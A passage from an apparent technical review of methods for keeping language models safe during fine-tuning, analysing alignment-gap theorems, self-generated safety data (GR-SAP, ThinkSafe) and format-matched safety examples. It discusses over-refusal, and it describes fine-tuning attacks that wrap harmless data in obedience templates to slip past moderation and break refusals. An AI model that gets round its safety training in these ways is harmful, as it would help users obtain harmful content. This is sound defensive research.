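Suppose the clinic's proxy has perfect answers, λ is so large that the 1/λ term is negligible, and the inputs differ by a total variation distance of only 0.01. With C = 450, the bound is still 18. A gap of 18 would mean the original answers were typically about 66 million times less likely under the model than under the best predictor. A real model trained on such a good proxy would probably do far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

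The 1/λ term matters less than these figures suggest, because the clinic can measure how well its model fits the proxy. In the earlier example with a threshold, the model's proxy loss was only 0.05 above the lowest possible, whatever C and λ were. The clinic can't measure the mismatch terms without the original data.

*GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses the theorem to support a method in which the model generates the proxy itself. It bounds the mismatch terms by KL divergence using Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). Training then uses r = 0.1, where the 1/λ term alone is 18C. *ThinkSafe* (2026) derives the same inequality for another method that uses a model's own answers. It notes that the analysis does not establish that training on a finite dataset fits the whole population well, or that safety carries over to a different distribution of prompts.

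Theorem 1 identifies where errors can come from but does not predict how large they will be. It gives only an upper bound, so a proxy with a bound of 5C may still produce a smaller gap than one with a bound of 3C. Proving that mismatch causes harm would require a lower bound. The idealised model provides one in a special case. On an input that occurs in the proxy but not in the task data, the model copies the proxy, so its gap is exactly KL(μ_s(x)‖μ̂(x)). Even this gap may be harmless if the two distributions differ only in how they word refusals.

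### Context overlap and the cost to the task

Theorem 2 limits what the proxy costs the new task. It depends on context overlap, which Chen and colleagues define as the overlap between the supports of D̂ and D_f, that is, the inputs that have a positive frequency in both the proxy and the task data. The bound is

G_f(P) ≤ λ Σ D̂(x) KL(μ̂(x)‖μ_f(x))

where the sum covers only the shared inputs. The proof compares P with a hybrid model that gives the task's answers on every task input and the proxy's answers everywhere else. The hybrid has the lowest possible task loss. Since P minimises the combined loss, it can have a higher task loss than the hybrid only if it makes up for this with a lower proxy loss, weighted by λ. The most it could gain in this way is the hybrid's excess loss on the proxy, and the hybrid departs from the proxy's answers only on shared inputs. Without any shared inputs,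 the capability gap is zero at every λ.

Suppose the clinic's two datasets share only one input, "What was Anna Berg diagnosed with?", which makes up 1% of each. The response is a refusal 95% of the time in the proxy and 5% of the time in the task data, so the KL divergence is 2.65. The bound on the capability gap is 0.003 at λ = 1/9 and 0.027 at λ = 1. The idealised model's actual gaps are about 0.0004 and 0.005, so the bound is five to seven times too high, but still much closer than Theorem 1's. A capability gap of 0.005 looks negligible because it is an average over all inputs, but at λ = 1 half of the doctors who ask about Anna Berg get a refusal.

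Chen and colleagues also claim in their methods section that more context overlap leads to less safety. Their theorems do not prove this, because Theorem 2 concerns only capability and Theorem 1 has no term for overlap. The claim does hold for the idealised model with a perfect proxy, because that model's answers can differ from the original ones only on inputs that also occur in the task data. Some behavioural evidence also supports it. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports harmful response rates up to 10.33 percentage points higher when a model's original alignment data resembled the task data than when it did not. The paper measures resemblance by the similarity of hidden states, so it also counts examples that are similar but not identical.

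### What the proofs assume about the model and its training

Assumption 1 in the paper is too weak for the proof. It requires log P(y|x) ≤ C, but the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so every model meets this condition with C = 0. The proof needs |log P(y|x)| ≤ C, which means that every answer must have a probability of at least e⁻ᶜ. The assumption's title, "Bounded log probability", suggests that Chen and colleagues intended this stronger condition.

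Assumption 2 requires that the model can learn the answer distributions of all three datasets. Chen and colleagues state this as a requirement that, for any given input, some setting of the weights produces the right distribution. The proofs need a stronger condition. Theorem 1 requires a single setting that reproduces the proxy's answers on all inputs, and Theorem 2 requires a single setting that reproduces the hybrid model.

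Whether a real network can do this depends on its spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two small models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty on changes to the models' predictions for text they had generated themselves. English and Spanish texts have hardly any inputs in common, so according to Theorem 2 a model trained with the penalty should be able to learn Spanish with almost no loss in English. The model with 20 tokens of earlier training per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The other had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter and was close to its capacity, and it got worse in English whenever it improved in Spanish. A model with little spare capacity therefore faces a tradeoff under the penalty even when the two datasets do not overlap. The models had only a few million parameters, but many small models in practical use have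 also been trained for a very long time.

A dataset of fixed refusals, such as a list of 500 identical ones, also does not meet the theorem's conditions. If each request in the proxy has exactly one target answer, the proxy gives every other answer probability zero. If the original data contain any of those other answers, E[KL(μ_s‖μ̂)] and the bound are both infinite. Under the stronger form of Assumption 1, a model must give every answer at least probability e⁻ᶜ, so it cannot reproduce a distribution with zeros, and Assumption 2 fails. The theorem does work for a proxy whose answers vary, such as a large set of replies sampled from a model.

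Theorems 1 and 2 also assume that training finds the exact minimum of the combined population loss. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, prove that forgetting is possible even when training includes all the old data, which corresponds to a perfect proxy. They study a small network that learns a series of binary classification tasks whose inputs each combine a useful feature with noise. If the noise from later tasks outweighs the signal from an earlier one, the network can go from classifying new examples of the earlier task almost perfectly to doing little better than chance. This network is very different from a language model, but the proof shows that having the right data is not enough to prevent forgetting.

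Training choices can also make a large difference. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, lowered the share of unsafe answers by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps. They argue that poor optimisation often causes the loss of safety that other researchers attribute to an inherent trade-off. Chen and colleagues describe their results as fundamental limits, but upper bounds on the two gaps cannot rule out a method that makes both small at once.

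### Staying near the reference model's weights

The other method needs no proxy. The developer starts from the reference model's weights θ_s and minimises the task loss subject to ‖θ − θ_s‖ ≤ ε₂, where ε₂ is the greatest distance the weights may move. Theorem 3 assumes that within this neighbourhood the loss on the original alignment data changes by at most L_s per unit of distance. It follows almost at once that

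G_s(P_θ) ≤ G_s(P_θs) + L_s ε₂

The new model's gap is the reference model's gap plus the change in loss, which is at most L_s times the distance between the two models. This bound applies to every model in the neighbourhood, because the proof does not use the fact that θ minimises the task loss.

The clinic can choose ε₂ but cannot calculate L_s, which depends on the original alignment data. L_s also has to cover the steepest direction in the neighbourhood, even if training never moves the weights that way. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the direction of the move is the central issue. Springer and colleagues assume that the reference model reproduces the alignment data perfectly, in which case the loss they study is exactly the safety alignment gap. For small moves, they prove a lower bound on it:

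G_s(P_θ) ≥ ½‖F^½ Π(θ − θ_s)‖² − O(‖θ − θ_s‖³)

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a small weight change in each direction affects the model's answers. Π keeps only the part of the move in the most sensitive directions. Two models at the same distance from the reference can therefore have very different gaps, although Theorem 3 gives them the same limit.

Springer and colleagues also prove that training can drift into these sensitive directions even if its first steps avoid them, because the slope of the task loss changes during training. Under their conditions, the loss of safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time early in training. They call this outcome inevitable, but it depends on a condition about the curvature of the task loss that took too much computation to check in large models. They instead tested a simpler score for how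 far a model had moved in the sensitive directions. The score separated most harmful tasks from harmless ones with full fine-tuning, but had no clear relation to harmfulness with LoRA.

Theorem 4 limits the capability gap of the model that stays near the reference. Let g be the gradient of the task loss at the reference weights, and let L′ be a smoothness constant that limits how quickly this gradient can change nearby. The theorem states that

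G_f(P_θ) ≤ G_f(P_θs) − ‖g‖²/(2L′)

To prove it, Chen and colleagues take a single step of length ‖g‖/L′ from θ_s against the gradient. This lowers the task loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2L′), and the best model in the neighbourhood must do at least as well. But this argument works only if the step stays inside the neighbourhood, so ε₂ must be at least ‖g‖/L′. The theorem omits this condition and is false without it.

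A simple example shows the problem. Let the task loss be ½‖θ − θ*‖², with the reference weights at distance 1 from the best weights θ*. Then ‖g‖ and L′ are both 1, and according to the theorem the loss falls by at least 0.5, which would bring it to zero. If the weights may move only 0.1, however, the lowest loss they can reach is ½ × 0.9² = 0.405, an improvement of 0.095. For a neighbourhood smaller than ‖g‖/L′, the step has to stop at the edge, and the same proof then guarantees an improvement of

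ε₂‖g‖ − ½L′ε₂²

In this corrected version, when the permitted distance ε₂ is small, the guaranteed gain on the task is about ε₂‖g‖ and the possible loss of safety is L_s ε₂. Halving ε₂ roughly halves both. A small neighbourhood therefore gives a good trade-off between safety and capability only if the task loss falls steeply near the reference model while the original alignment loss is fairly flat.

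### A test on Orca

Chen and colleagues tested their theorems with Llama-2-7B. They first aligned the base model by training all its weights for three passes on Orca, a collection of summarisation, reasoning and other instructions with answers by GPT-4, and treated Orca as the original alignment data. They then used LoRA, which adjusted about 8.4 million parameters, to fine-tune the aligned model on 20,000 examples from Alpaca, Open-Platypus (reasoning problems) or Commitpackft (requests to modify code). They estimated the safety alignment gap as the fine-tuned model's average loss on 20,000 Orca training examples minus the aligned model's average loss on the same examples.

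Orca is a general instruction dataset, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how the models responded to harmful requests. Their experiments therefore test how well a model retains a dataset. *Replay on Demand* (2026), which deals with further pre-training, argues that the loss on replayed data can reveal forgetting only as far as those data represent the abilities that matter. Orca's training examples represent refusal poorly if they contain few harmful requests. They also cannot show whether the model has kept a general ability or only memorised those examples.

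Chen and colleagues designed a good test of proxy quality, comparing Alpaca, Alpaca-GPT-4 and Orca itself as proxies. Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT-4 have the same inputs, but an older model, text-davinci-003, wrote the answers in Alpaca, while GPT-4 wrote those in Alpaca-GPT-4. At every positive λ they tried, Alpaca-GPT-4 led to a smaller gap than Alpaca, and Orca led to the smallest. Since the inputs were identical, the difference between the two Alpaca versions must come from the answers. It may reflect little more than GPT-4's style, though, because a model just trained on GPT-4's phrasing will more easily predict GPT-4's answers in Orca.

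An experiment by Marek and colleagues shows that a mismatched substitute can be worse than none. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a hardware description language, and added text from OLMo 3's training data because Llama's own data are not public. Training the model to predict this text made it forget more than ordinary fine-tuning did. When they instead penalised the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on the same text, the model forgot almost nothing. The KL penalty takes its targets from the original model, which in the terms of Theorem 1 removes the mismatch between the original model's answers and the proxy's and leaves only the mismatch of inputs. They measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, so the result may not hold for refusals.

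To test the effect of context overlap, Chen and colleagues used Orca as the proxy and varied λ from 0.1 to 0.9. The capability gap was smallest for Commitpackft, which they attribute to the small overlap between requests about code and Orca's general text. Alpaca's inputs are much like Orca's, and its capability gap was larger. However, Theorem 2 counts inputs as overlapping only if they occur in both datasets, and Alpaca and Orca probably share few instructions word for word. If so, the theorem would predict almost no capability gap for any of the three tasks. The experiment supports a looser idea, that similar inputs compete for the same weights, but the tasks also differ in many other ways, including how much the model had to learn.

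For the method without a proxy, Chen and colleagues replaced the fixed limit on distance from the reference weights with a penalty, λ‖θ − θ_s‖². A stronger penalty gave a smaller safety alignment gap across the task datasets, as Theorem 3 would suggest. Compared with training on a proxy, staying near the reference weights kept the safety alignment gap small but left a larger capability gap. Equal values of λ do not mean equally strong penalties in the two methods, because λ multiplies a loss when training on a proxy and a squared distance here.

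## Can public or model-generated data replace the original alignment data?

The clinic's 500 refusals come from a public dataset whose makers never saw the clinic's chat model. The model itself may be a better source of refusals, because it was trained on the original alignment data and can still reproduce some of it.

### Recovering training examples from a model

A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed format, with markers that show who is speaking. Developers usually introduce these markers only in the last stages of training, so the model associates them with the training examples from those stages. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. They generated a million texts this way and searched the 939,000 examples in OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning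 data for the closest match to each.

Many of the texts were near copies. One was a multiple-choice arithmetic problem that differed from a training example mainly in its wrong options. A character-by-character comparison gave the pair a similarity of 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for calling a text memorised. Barbero and colleagues also compared the pair's embeddings, vectors of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and found a similarity of 0.986. They estimate that comparing characters undercounts such copies by at least a factor of ten.

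Barbero and colleagues then trained the OLMo 2 7B base model on about 930,000 extracted examples. On most of eight benchmarks, its scores were close to or higher than those of a model trained on the original data, but on a test of following instructions it scored 50.3%, compared with 66.2% for the other model. They suspect that the extracted data contained too few instruction-following examples. They use "alignment data" broadly, to include mathematics and reasoning, and none of the eight benchmarks measures safety.

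The clinic could have the same problem with rare kinds of refusal. Training examples were more likely to reappear if the model had seen many similar ones, so the model might never generate an unusual request for someone else's diagnosis. The method also offers no control over the topic, so the clinic might have to sort through many arithmetic problems to find a few hundred refusals.

### How GR-SAP generates safety data

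Fang and colleagues designed GR-SAP to produce safety examples on chosen topics. They tell the model that it refused a request that raised concerns about, say, theft, and ask it to repeat the request. They also start its reply with "Sure, the specific request is", so that the model continues with a request. Repeating this 512 times for each of 38 topics gives 19,456 queries. The topics include privacy violation and drug abuse but not medical advice, which the clinic would probably want to add.

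Three filters then remove near duplicates, queries unrelated to their topic, and queries that are unusually predictable or unpredictable to a small language model. The chat model answers each remaining query in a new conversation. WildGuard, a guard model trained to detect unsafe answers, checks each query together with its answer. If it flags the answer, the chat model receives the query again with a note that the request is harmful and an instruction to refuse, and the refusal replaces the unsafe answer. The whole process takes about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU.

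Fang and colleagues mix the resulting safety data into the task data for fine-tuning. They call queries with a flagged answer "difficult" and draw half of the safety examples from them when there are enough. These queries typically make up less than 10% of the generated data, so this makes them at least five times as common among the safety examples.

Their theory covers a simpler procedure, without the rewriting. Let C_s be the distribution of queries and answers in the original alignment data, and Ĉ the distribution in the generated data. If P_ref is the model before fine-tuning, which writes the answers, then

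KL(C_s‖Ĉ) = KL(D_s‖D̂) + E[KL(μ_s‖P_ref)]

This follows because the probability of a pair is the probability of its query times the probability of its answer given the query, so its logarithm is a sum. Fang and colleagues call KL(D_s‖D̂) the query shift and E[KL(μ_s‖P_ref)] the alignment residual. If the original data contain a kind of request that the model never generates, the query shift is infinite. The alignment residual measures how well the model learned its original answers. Fang and colleagues consider it negligible because large models can represent such data well, yet they rewrite answers because the model sometimes gets them wrong.

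### Results for four models

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five tasks: school mathematics, competition mathematics, sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical examination questions. They used a mixing ratio of 0.1 and ran every experiment three times. To measure safety, they gave the models harmful requests from four test sets (BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, WildGuard and WildJailbreak) and used the WildGuard model to judge the answers.

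They compared GR-SAP with two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. For OLMo 2, whose alignment data are public, they also tested the original data. The table gives harmful response rates, averaged over the five tasks except in the column for the starting model.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Original data | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.60% | 0.50% |
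| Llama 3 | 3.73% | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | – | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39% | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | – | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 37.25% | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | – | 13.68% |

GR-SAP clearly did best on Llama 3. On Qwen2.5 and Mistral it was about level with Aegis, since their scores differed by about one percentage point, less than the variation between Aegis runs. Fine-tuning with BeaverTails left three of the four models far less safe than fine-tuning with no safety data.

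GR-SAP matched the original alignment data on OLMo 2, but this result is less informative than it looks. The model lost only 0.35 percentage points of safety without any protection, so there was little for either dataset to preserve. OLMo 2 also had an advantage on the test, because its original safety data come partly from WildGuard and WildJailbreak, which supplied two of the four test sets.

Compared with using no safety data, Aegis raised the harmful response rate by 1.6 points for OLMo 2, which was the safest model to begin with, and lowered it by 2.7 points for Llama 3, 4.6 for Qwen2.5 and 32.7 for Mistral. This is what we would expect if fine-tuning pulls each model towards the behaviour in the proxy, which is an improvement only if the proxy is safer than the model. Aegis may also suit Mistral because its wording is familiar. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reports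 that most of the answers come from an earlier Mistral model and that Gemma 2 wrote the other 5,200, which are all refusals. The experiment can't separate the effect of familiar wording from that of the refusals.

GR-SAP lowered task accuracy by less than one percentage point in most cases. But Mistral's score fell from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions and from 82.4% to 73.1% on pronouns, although both scores varied a lot between runs. With Aegis, the public dataset, Mistral scored 55.0% and 80.8%, so a clinic using Mistral would have some reason to prefer Aegis.

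### Does resemblance to the original data explain the results?

Fang and colleagues argue that GR-SAP works because its data resemble the original alignment data. They measured the resemblance with a score that Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in *MAUVE* (2021) to compare machine-written text with human text. To compute the score, every text is converted to an embedding, and similar embeddings are grouped into clusters. The share of each dataset in each cluster then gives two distributions, P and Q.

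Since the KL divergence between P and Q can be infinite, MAUVE compares each with a mixture, R = aP + (1 − a)Q, and plots a point for every a between 0 and 1:

(exp(−c KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c KL(P‖R)))

The score is the area under the resulting curve. It equals 1 only if P and Q are identical, and the constant c determines how quickly it falls as they move apart. Fang and colleagues set c to 2 and compared 10,000 examples from each dataset with OLMo 2's original safety data:

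| Dataset | Queries | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.316 | 0.219 |
| BeaverTails | 0.309 | 0.265 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.252 | 0.249 |
| GR-SAP | 0.455 | 0.646 |

GR-SAP has the highest scores, and Fang and colleagues conclude that the query shift is minimal. But two datasets with no clusters in common would still score about 0.17, because the points on the curve would be ((1 − a)², a²) and the area under it would be 1/6. Two datasets would get the query score of 0.455 if they matched perfectly on 45% of their contents and had nothing in common on the rest. Their total variation distance would then be 0.55. In Theorem 1, this mismatch alone would add 2.2C to the bound on the safety alignment gap, or 1.1C with the halved constants, which is enough to make the bound uninformative.

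The response scores are harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues embedded each response together with its query, and two distributions of query–response pairs can't be closer than the distributions of their queries. An exact measurement would therefore give GR-SAP a response score of at most 0.455, but the reported score is 0.646. The embeddings of the pairs must have lost some of the differences between the queries, perhaps because the responses are longer than the queries and refusals are much alike.

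The comparison between Aegis and BeaverTails is stronger evidence against resemblance as the main explanation. Their queries are about equally similar to the original ones, and BeaverTails' responses score slightly higher for similarity. Yet OLMo 2's harmful response rate was more than five times as high with BeaverTails as with Aegis. MAUVE gives every text the same weight, so a few hundred answers that comply with harmful requests would hardly change the score even if they caused most of the loss of safety.

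### Why BeaverTails made the models less safe

Fang and colleagues removed the answers labelled unsafe from both BeaverTails and Aegis before training the models. Such answers make up more than half of BeaverTails. The cause must therefore be the answers labelled safe, or how the models learned from them.

To build *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had Alpaca-7B answer questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The model had little safety training, and they sampled its answers at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words more common. Annotators labelled each question and answer, judged together, as safe if the pair posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, so a safe answer need not be a refusal. For example, a stranger might ask what Anna Berg was diagnosed with, and Alpaca, which has no medical records, might reply that it was probably flu. An annotator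 could reasonably call that exchange harmless, but a clinic's model that learns to answer such questions may reveal a real diagnosis.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. Ji and colleagues report that annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a pair was safe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models used as annotators gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20% of the BeaverTails samples. In the smaller version of the dataset, 12,892 of the 30,207 pairs are labeled safe. If half of the conflicts involve these pairs, a second annotator would call 12 to 23% of them unsafe. At that rate, the 717 safety examples in a training run on school mathematics would include roughly 80 to 170 disputed answers.

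This estimate may be too high, because some disagreements are about the rules rather than the answer. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined why labels change when a different safety policy is applied to the same data. The BeaverTails rules count a harmful question with a refusal as safe, whereas many moderation policies also consider the question's intent. A pair whose label changes for this reason can still be a good training example.

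Doubtful labels alone don't explain why BeaverTails did so much worse than Aegis. Aegis's annotators agreed only about 74% of the time, although they had more kinds of label to choose from. A more likely explanation is that Ghosh and colleagues added 5,200 refusals to Aegis after noticing that their first set of answers contained few. These additions make up 30% of all the query–response pairs before the unsafe ones are removed. They also had three language models, chosen for their agreement with WildGuard, check the answers in conversations that human annotators had labeled unsafe. The answers that remained in Aegis were therefore more likely to satisfy the guard model that Fang and colleagues used for grading.

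Ghosh and colleagues built Aegis to train guard models, and Ji and colleagues built BeaverTails to train guard models and to supply human preferences for RLHF. A bad answer with the right label is useful for both purposes, and a dull or evasive answer does no harm. But neither dataset was primarily meant to provide answers for a model to imitate, and in supervised fine-tuning the model copies whatever answers are left. Fang and colleagues did not try keeping the BeaverTails questions and replacing the answers with refusals, or removing only the answers that a second guard model rejects. Either experiment could help show which feature of BeaverTails caused the damage.

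### Rewriting the unsafe answers

They did run a similar test on GR-SAP's own data, which shows how much the answers matter. They fine-tuned Llama 3 with the generated data at each stage of processing and measured the average harmful response rate:

| Safety data for Llama 3 | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28% |
| Generated data, unprocessed | 5.91% |
| After all three query filters | 5.99% |
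| Unsafe answers removed | 4.99% |
| Unsafe answers rewritten as refusals | 0.58% |

The unprocessed data gave almost no protection, and filtering the queries made no clear difference. Rewriting the unsafe answers in the data lowered the rate of unsafe answers from the model from about 6% to less than 1%. OLMo 2 gave few unsafe answers to begin with, and its rate was between 0.50% and 0.57% with every version of the data.

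The unprocessed data could be expected, at most, to preserve the model's earlier behaviour. Its answers are samples from P_ref, so training on them penalises KL divergence from the safety-aligned reference model and serves the same purpose as using that model directly. A perfect copy of Llama 3 would have kept its original harmful response rate of 3.73%, so resemblance to the original model can't explain the much lower rate of 0.58%. GR-SAP gave Llama 3 additional safety training, using corrections from WildGuard.

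Fang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the difficult requests, which lie at the boundary of what the model refuses. This is plausible, because a model learns little from examples it already answers correctly. However, the rewritten answers make up half of the safety examples, far more than their natural share. The experiment has no run in which they appear at their natural frequency, so it can't separate the benefit of the corrections from the benefit of repeating them.

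The same guard model, WildGuard, selected the answers to rewrite and graded the fine-tuned models. Llama 3's large improvement is probably real, since an ordinary refusal is easy to recognise and another guard model would most likely classify it the same way. But if WildGuard misses a kind of unsafe answer, GR-SAP leaves it in the training data and the test doesn't count it. Fang and colleagues compared WildGuard with a second guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, only on the models before fine-tuning. The two gave similar average rates of unsafe answers for three models but not for Mistral, where WildGuard classified 37.25% of answers as unsafe and Llama-Guard-3-8B only 23.60%.

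Fang and colleagues also report no test of over-refusal. One query Llama 3 generated is a request for a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel, and they present Llama 3's agreement to help as an example of a harmful output. If WildGuard flags the answer, the model learns to refuse such requests from novelists. A clinic would face the same problem with the parent who asks about a sedative. The five tasks would not reveal over-refusal because they consist of mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions.

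### More safety data and less safety

The amount of generated data matters too. Fang and colleagues varied the mixing ratio from 0 to 0.3 and usually found the lowest harmful response rate near 0.1. When Llama 3 was fine-tuned on school mathematics, its harmful response rate on WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, rose from 0.86% at the best ratio to 8.07% as the ratio approached 0.3. With competition mathematics, it rose from 0.62% to 4.54%. The 8.07% for school mathematics is still well below the 22.88% that the model reached without safety data.

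The 1/λ term in Theorem 1 shrinks from 18C to 4.7C as r rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a reversal, but it can't rule one out because it is only an upper bound. The idealised model can't explain the increase either, since a higher r only moves its answers closer to the proxy's.

Fang and colleagues suggest that adding a lot of data introduces noise that blurs the model's safety boundaries. A shortage of rewritten answers may be another cause. At r = 0.3, a run on 7,168 examples needs 2,150 safety examples, of which 1,075 should be difficult. About 17,500 queries remain after the first query filter. If fewer than 10% of them lead to unsafe answers, they yield fewer than 1,750 difficult examples, and the other two filters reduce that number further. If too few are left, the extra safety data are mostly easy examples, which did little for Llama 3 in the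 processing test. Researchers could check this by holding the share of rewritten answers constant while changing r.

### Self-written and teacher-written answers

GR-SAP takes both its queries and its answers from the model being fine-tuned. *ThinkSafe* changes only the source of the answers, so the contribution of self-generation is easier to see. It studies reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer and often become less safe when developers train them to reason. It tries to restore safety after this training, whereas GR-SAP tries to preserve it during fine-tuning.

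The method starts with harmful and harmless prompts from SafeChain, a public dataset. A frozen copy of the model answers the harmless prompts normally. For the harmful ones, it gets an added instruction that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. Llama-Guard-3-8B removes unsafe answers, and the model then trains on the rest without the added instruction.

*ThinkSafe* justifies the use of the model's own answers with a short calculation. Suppose the guard accepts a share α of the answers that the model would normally give to a prompt. Let P⁺ be the distribution of these accepted answers, so that P⁺(y) = P_ref(y)/α for each of them. If some other source of accepted answers has the distribution S, then

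KL(S‖P_ref) = −log α + KL(S‖P⁺)

With α = 0.4, any set of acceptable answers is at least 0.92 away from the old model, and only the model's own accepted answers reach this minimum. Answers from a teacher with a different style are further away. So are answers the model generates when instructed to refuse, because the instruction changes which acceptable answers the model tends to give. Self-generated answers are therefore closer on average than a teacher's only if the instruction changes them less than using the teacher would.

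The experiments covered seven models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The safety score is the average of three harmful response rates and the over-refusal rate, so lower is better. Training Qwen3-4B on self-generated answers lowered its score from 22.6% to 5.1% and raised its accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 74.5% to 77.2%. Like BeaverTails, SafeChain was made for safety training but made the model less safe when it trained on the dataset's original answers, which come from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The safety score rose to 31.6%, and the rate of unsafe answers on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, rose from 8.3% to 41.2%.

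Self-generated answers gave the best safety average for six of the seven models. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which averaged 13.6% with STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples with teacher-written reasoning, and 19.1% with self-generated answers (lower is safer). However, STAR-1 lowered the model's reasoning accuracy to 64.5%, while self-generated answers left it almost unchanged at 67.6%. The model also refused 12% of harmless requests after training on STAR-1, compared with 1.6% after training on self-generated answers. These comparisons don't isolate a single cause, since STAR-1 has different prompts and far fewer examples, and SafeChain's answers were written without an instruction to refuse.

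Two further tests separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the answers' source. In one, the models wrote their own answers without the instruction, and a prompt stayed in the training data only if all five sampled answers were safe. The safety average for Qwen3-8B was then 21.3%, slightly worse than the 19.6% before training and much worse than the 4.5% with the instruction. The filter explains much of this, because a prompt that the model answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance of passing. The training data therefore contain mostly prompts that the model already handles well. The result is similar to GR-SAP's for Llama 3 when unsafe answers were removed and not replaced.

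In the other test, two models of similar size but from different families were each trained on the other's answers, which were generated with an instruction to refuse. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's safety average rose by 14.3 percentage points when it was trained on Qwen3-1.7B's answers and by 8.0 when it was trained on its own. Its reasoning got worse with Qwen's answers and improved with its own. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when it was trained on DeepSeek's answers. In this test, the main advantage of self-generated answers was that they preserved the model's other abilities, while answers from a safer model could still improve safety more.

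As in GR-SAP, one guard model both filtered the training answers and graded most of the safety tests, but another, WildGuard, measured over-refusal. Over-refusal stayed low, rising from 0.8% to 2.8% for Qwen3-4B. The harmless prompts in the training data probably helped, and a clinic that uses GR-SAP could add its own, such as questions about safe doses with answers checked by its staff. *ThinkSafe* also cautions that self-generation assumes the model can still recognise harmful requests, which may not be true of a base model without safety training. Its experiments used only LoRA and single questions, so they don't show whether the method works when all the weights change or when a conversation becomes harmful over several turns.

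## Which safety examples protect a given model on a given task?

The clinic now has tens of thousands of safety examples to choose from, some public and some written by its own model. Using all of them would risk over-refusal, which *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reports. Researchers give conflicting advice on how to choose a smaller set of a hundred or so. Some recommend examples in the same format as the task data, some recommend examples as unlike the task data as possible, and some recommend requests that the model currently answers badly.

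### Examples in the format of the task

The idea of matching the format comes from *Do as I do (Safely)* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). The paper addresses the risk of customers fine-tuning a provider's model on harmless questions wrapped in a template that encourages obedience. One template tells the model that it is an "absolutely obedient agent", and another turns every question into a command. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any of these datasets, so a provider's filter would let them through.

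Their defence, Paraphrase, rewrites the safety examples for each customer. It gives a second language model four examples from the customer's data, along with a harmful request and its safe answer. That model then writes a new request and answer in the style of the four examples, keeping the content of the safe answer. If every example in the clinic's data were a note followed by the word "Summary:", a refusal to forge a prescription would get the same layout.

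Eiras and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b-Chat, which complied with none of their harmful instructions before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and put the harmful test requests into the same templates as the training data. With both templates combined, the harmful response rate was 79.8%. When Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples made up half of the training mix, the rate was 77.1% with the original examples and 0.2% with the same examples rewritten by Paraphrase. In most cases, the rewritten examples kept the rate below 5% even at 1% of the mix.

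Safety examples in the wrong format sometimes made models less safe. With the obedience template alone, adding the original safety examples raised the rate on PIQA from 8.3% to 25.2%. A model may learn from such a mix to be cautious with plain requests but obey templated ones. Models trained with Paraphrase usually refused more questions that only sound dangerous than models trained with other safety examples, though fewer than the original Llama-2, which refused 78% of them.

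These experiments involve a customer who wants to break the model's safety training. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied formats that an honest developer might use. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 harmless instructions that all asked for a poem, and the rate at which it gave harmful responses to harmful requests for poems rose by 39.4 percentage points. The rise was 16.6 points when they mixed in ordinary safety examples and 22.4 points with Paraphrase. When they mixed in 50 safety examples that also asked for a poem, a method they call SafeStyle, the rate fell by 1.5 points.

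The format mattered much less when the task data were varied. On Dolly, the same model's harmful response rate rose by 41.6 points without safety examples. It fell by 3.7 points with either ordinary safety examples or Paraphrase, and by 4.5 with SafeStyle. Matching the format therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the task data have one distinctive format, as the clinic's notes do. Paraphrase did no better than unmodified examples on poems, and the reason is less clear. A model asked to imitate four samples may copy their tone without always including the request for a poem, whereas SafeStyle inserts the request every time.

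### Examples unlike the task

Hsiung and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, but for an earlier stage, when a company is choosing examples to align a model that no customer has fine-tuned yet. They found that safety training lasts longer when its examples differ from the later task data.

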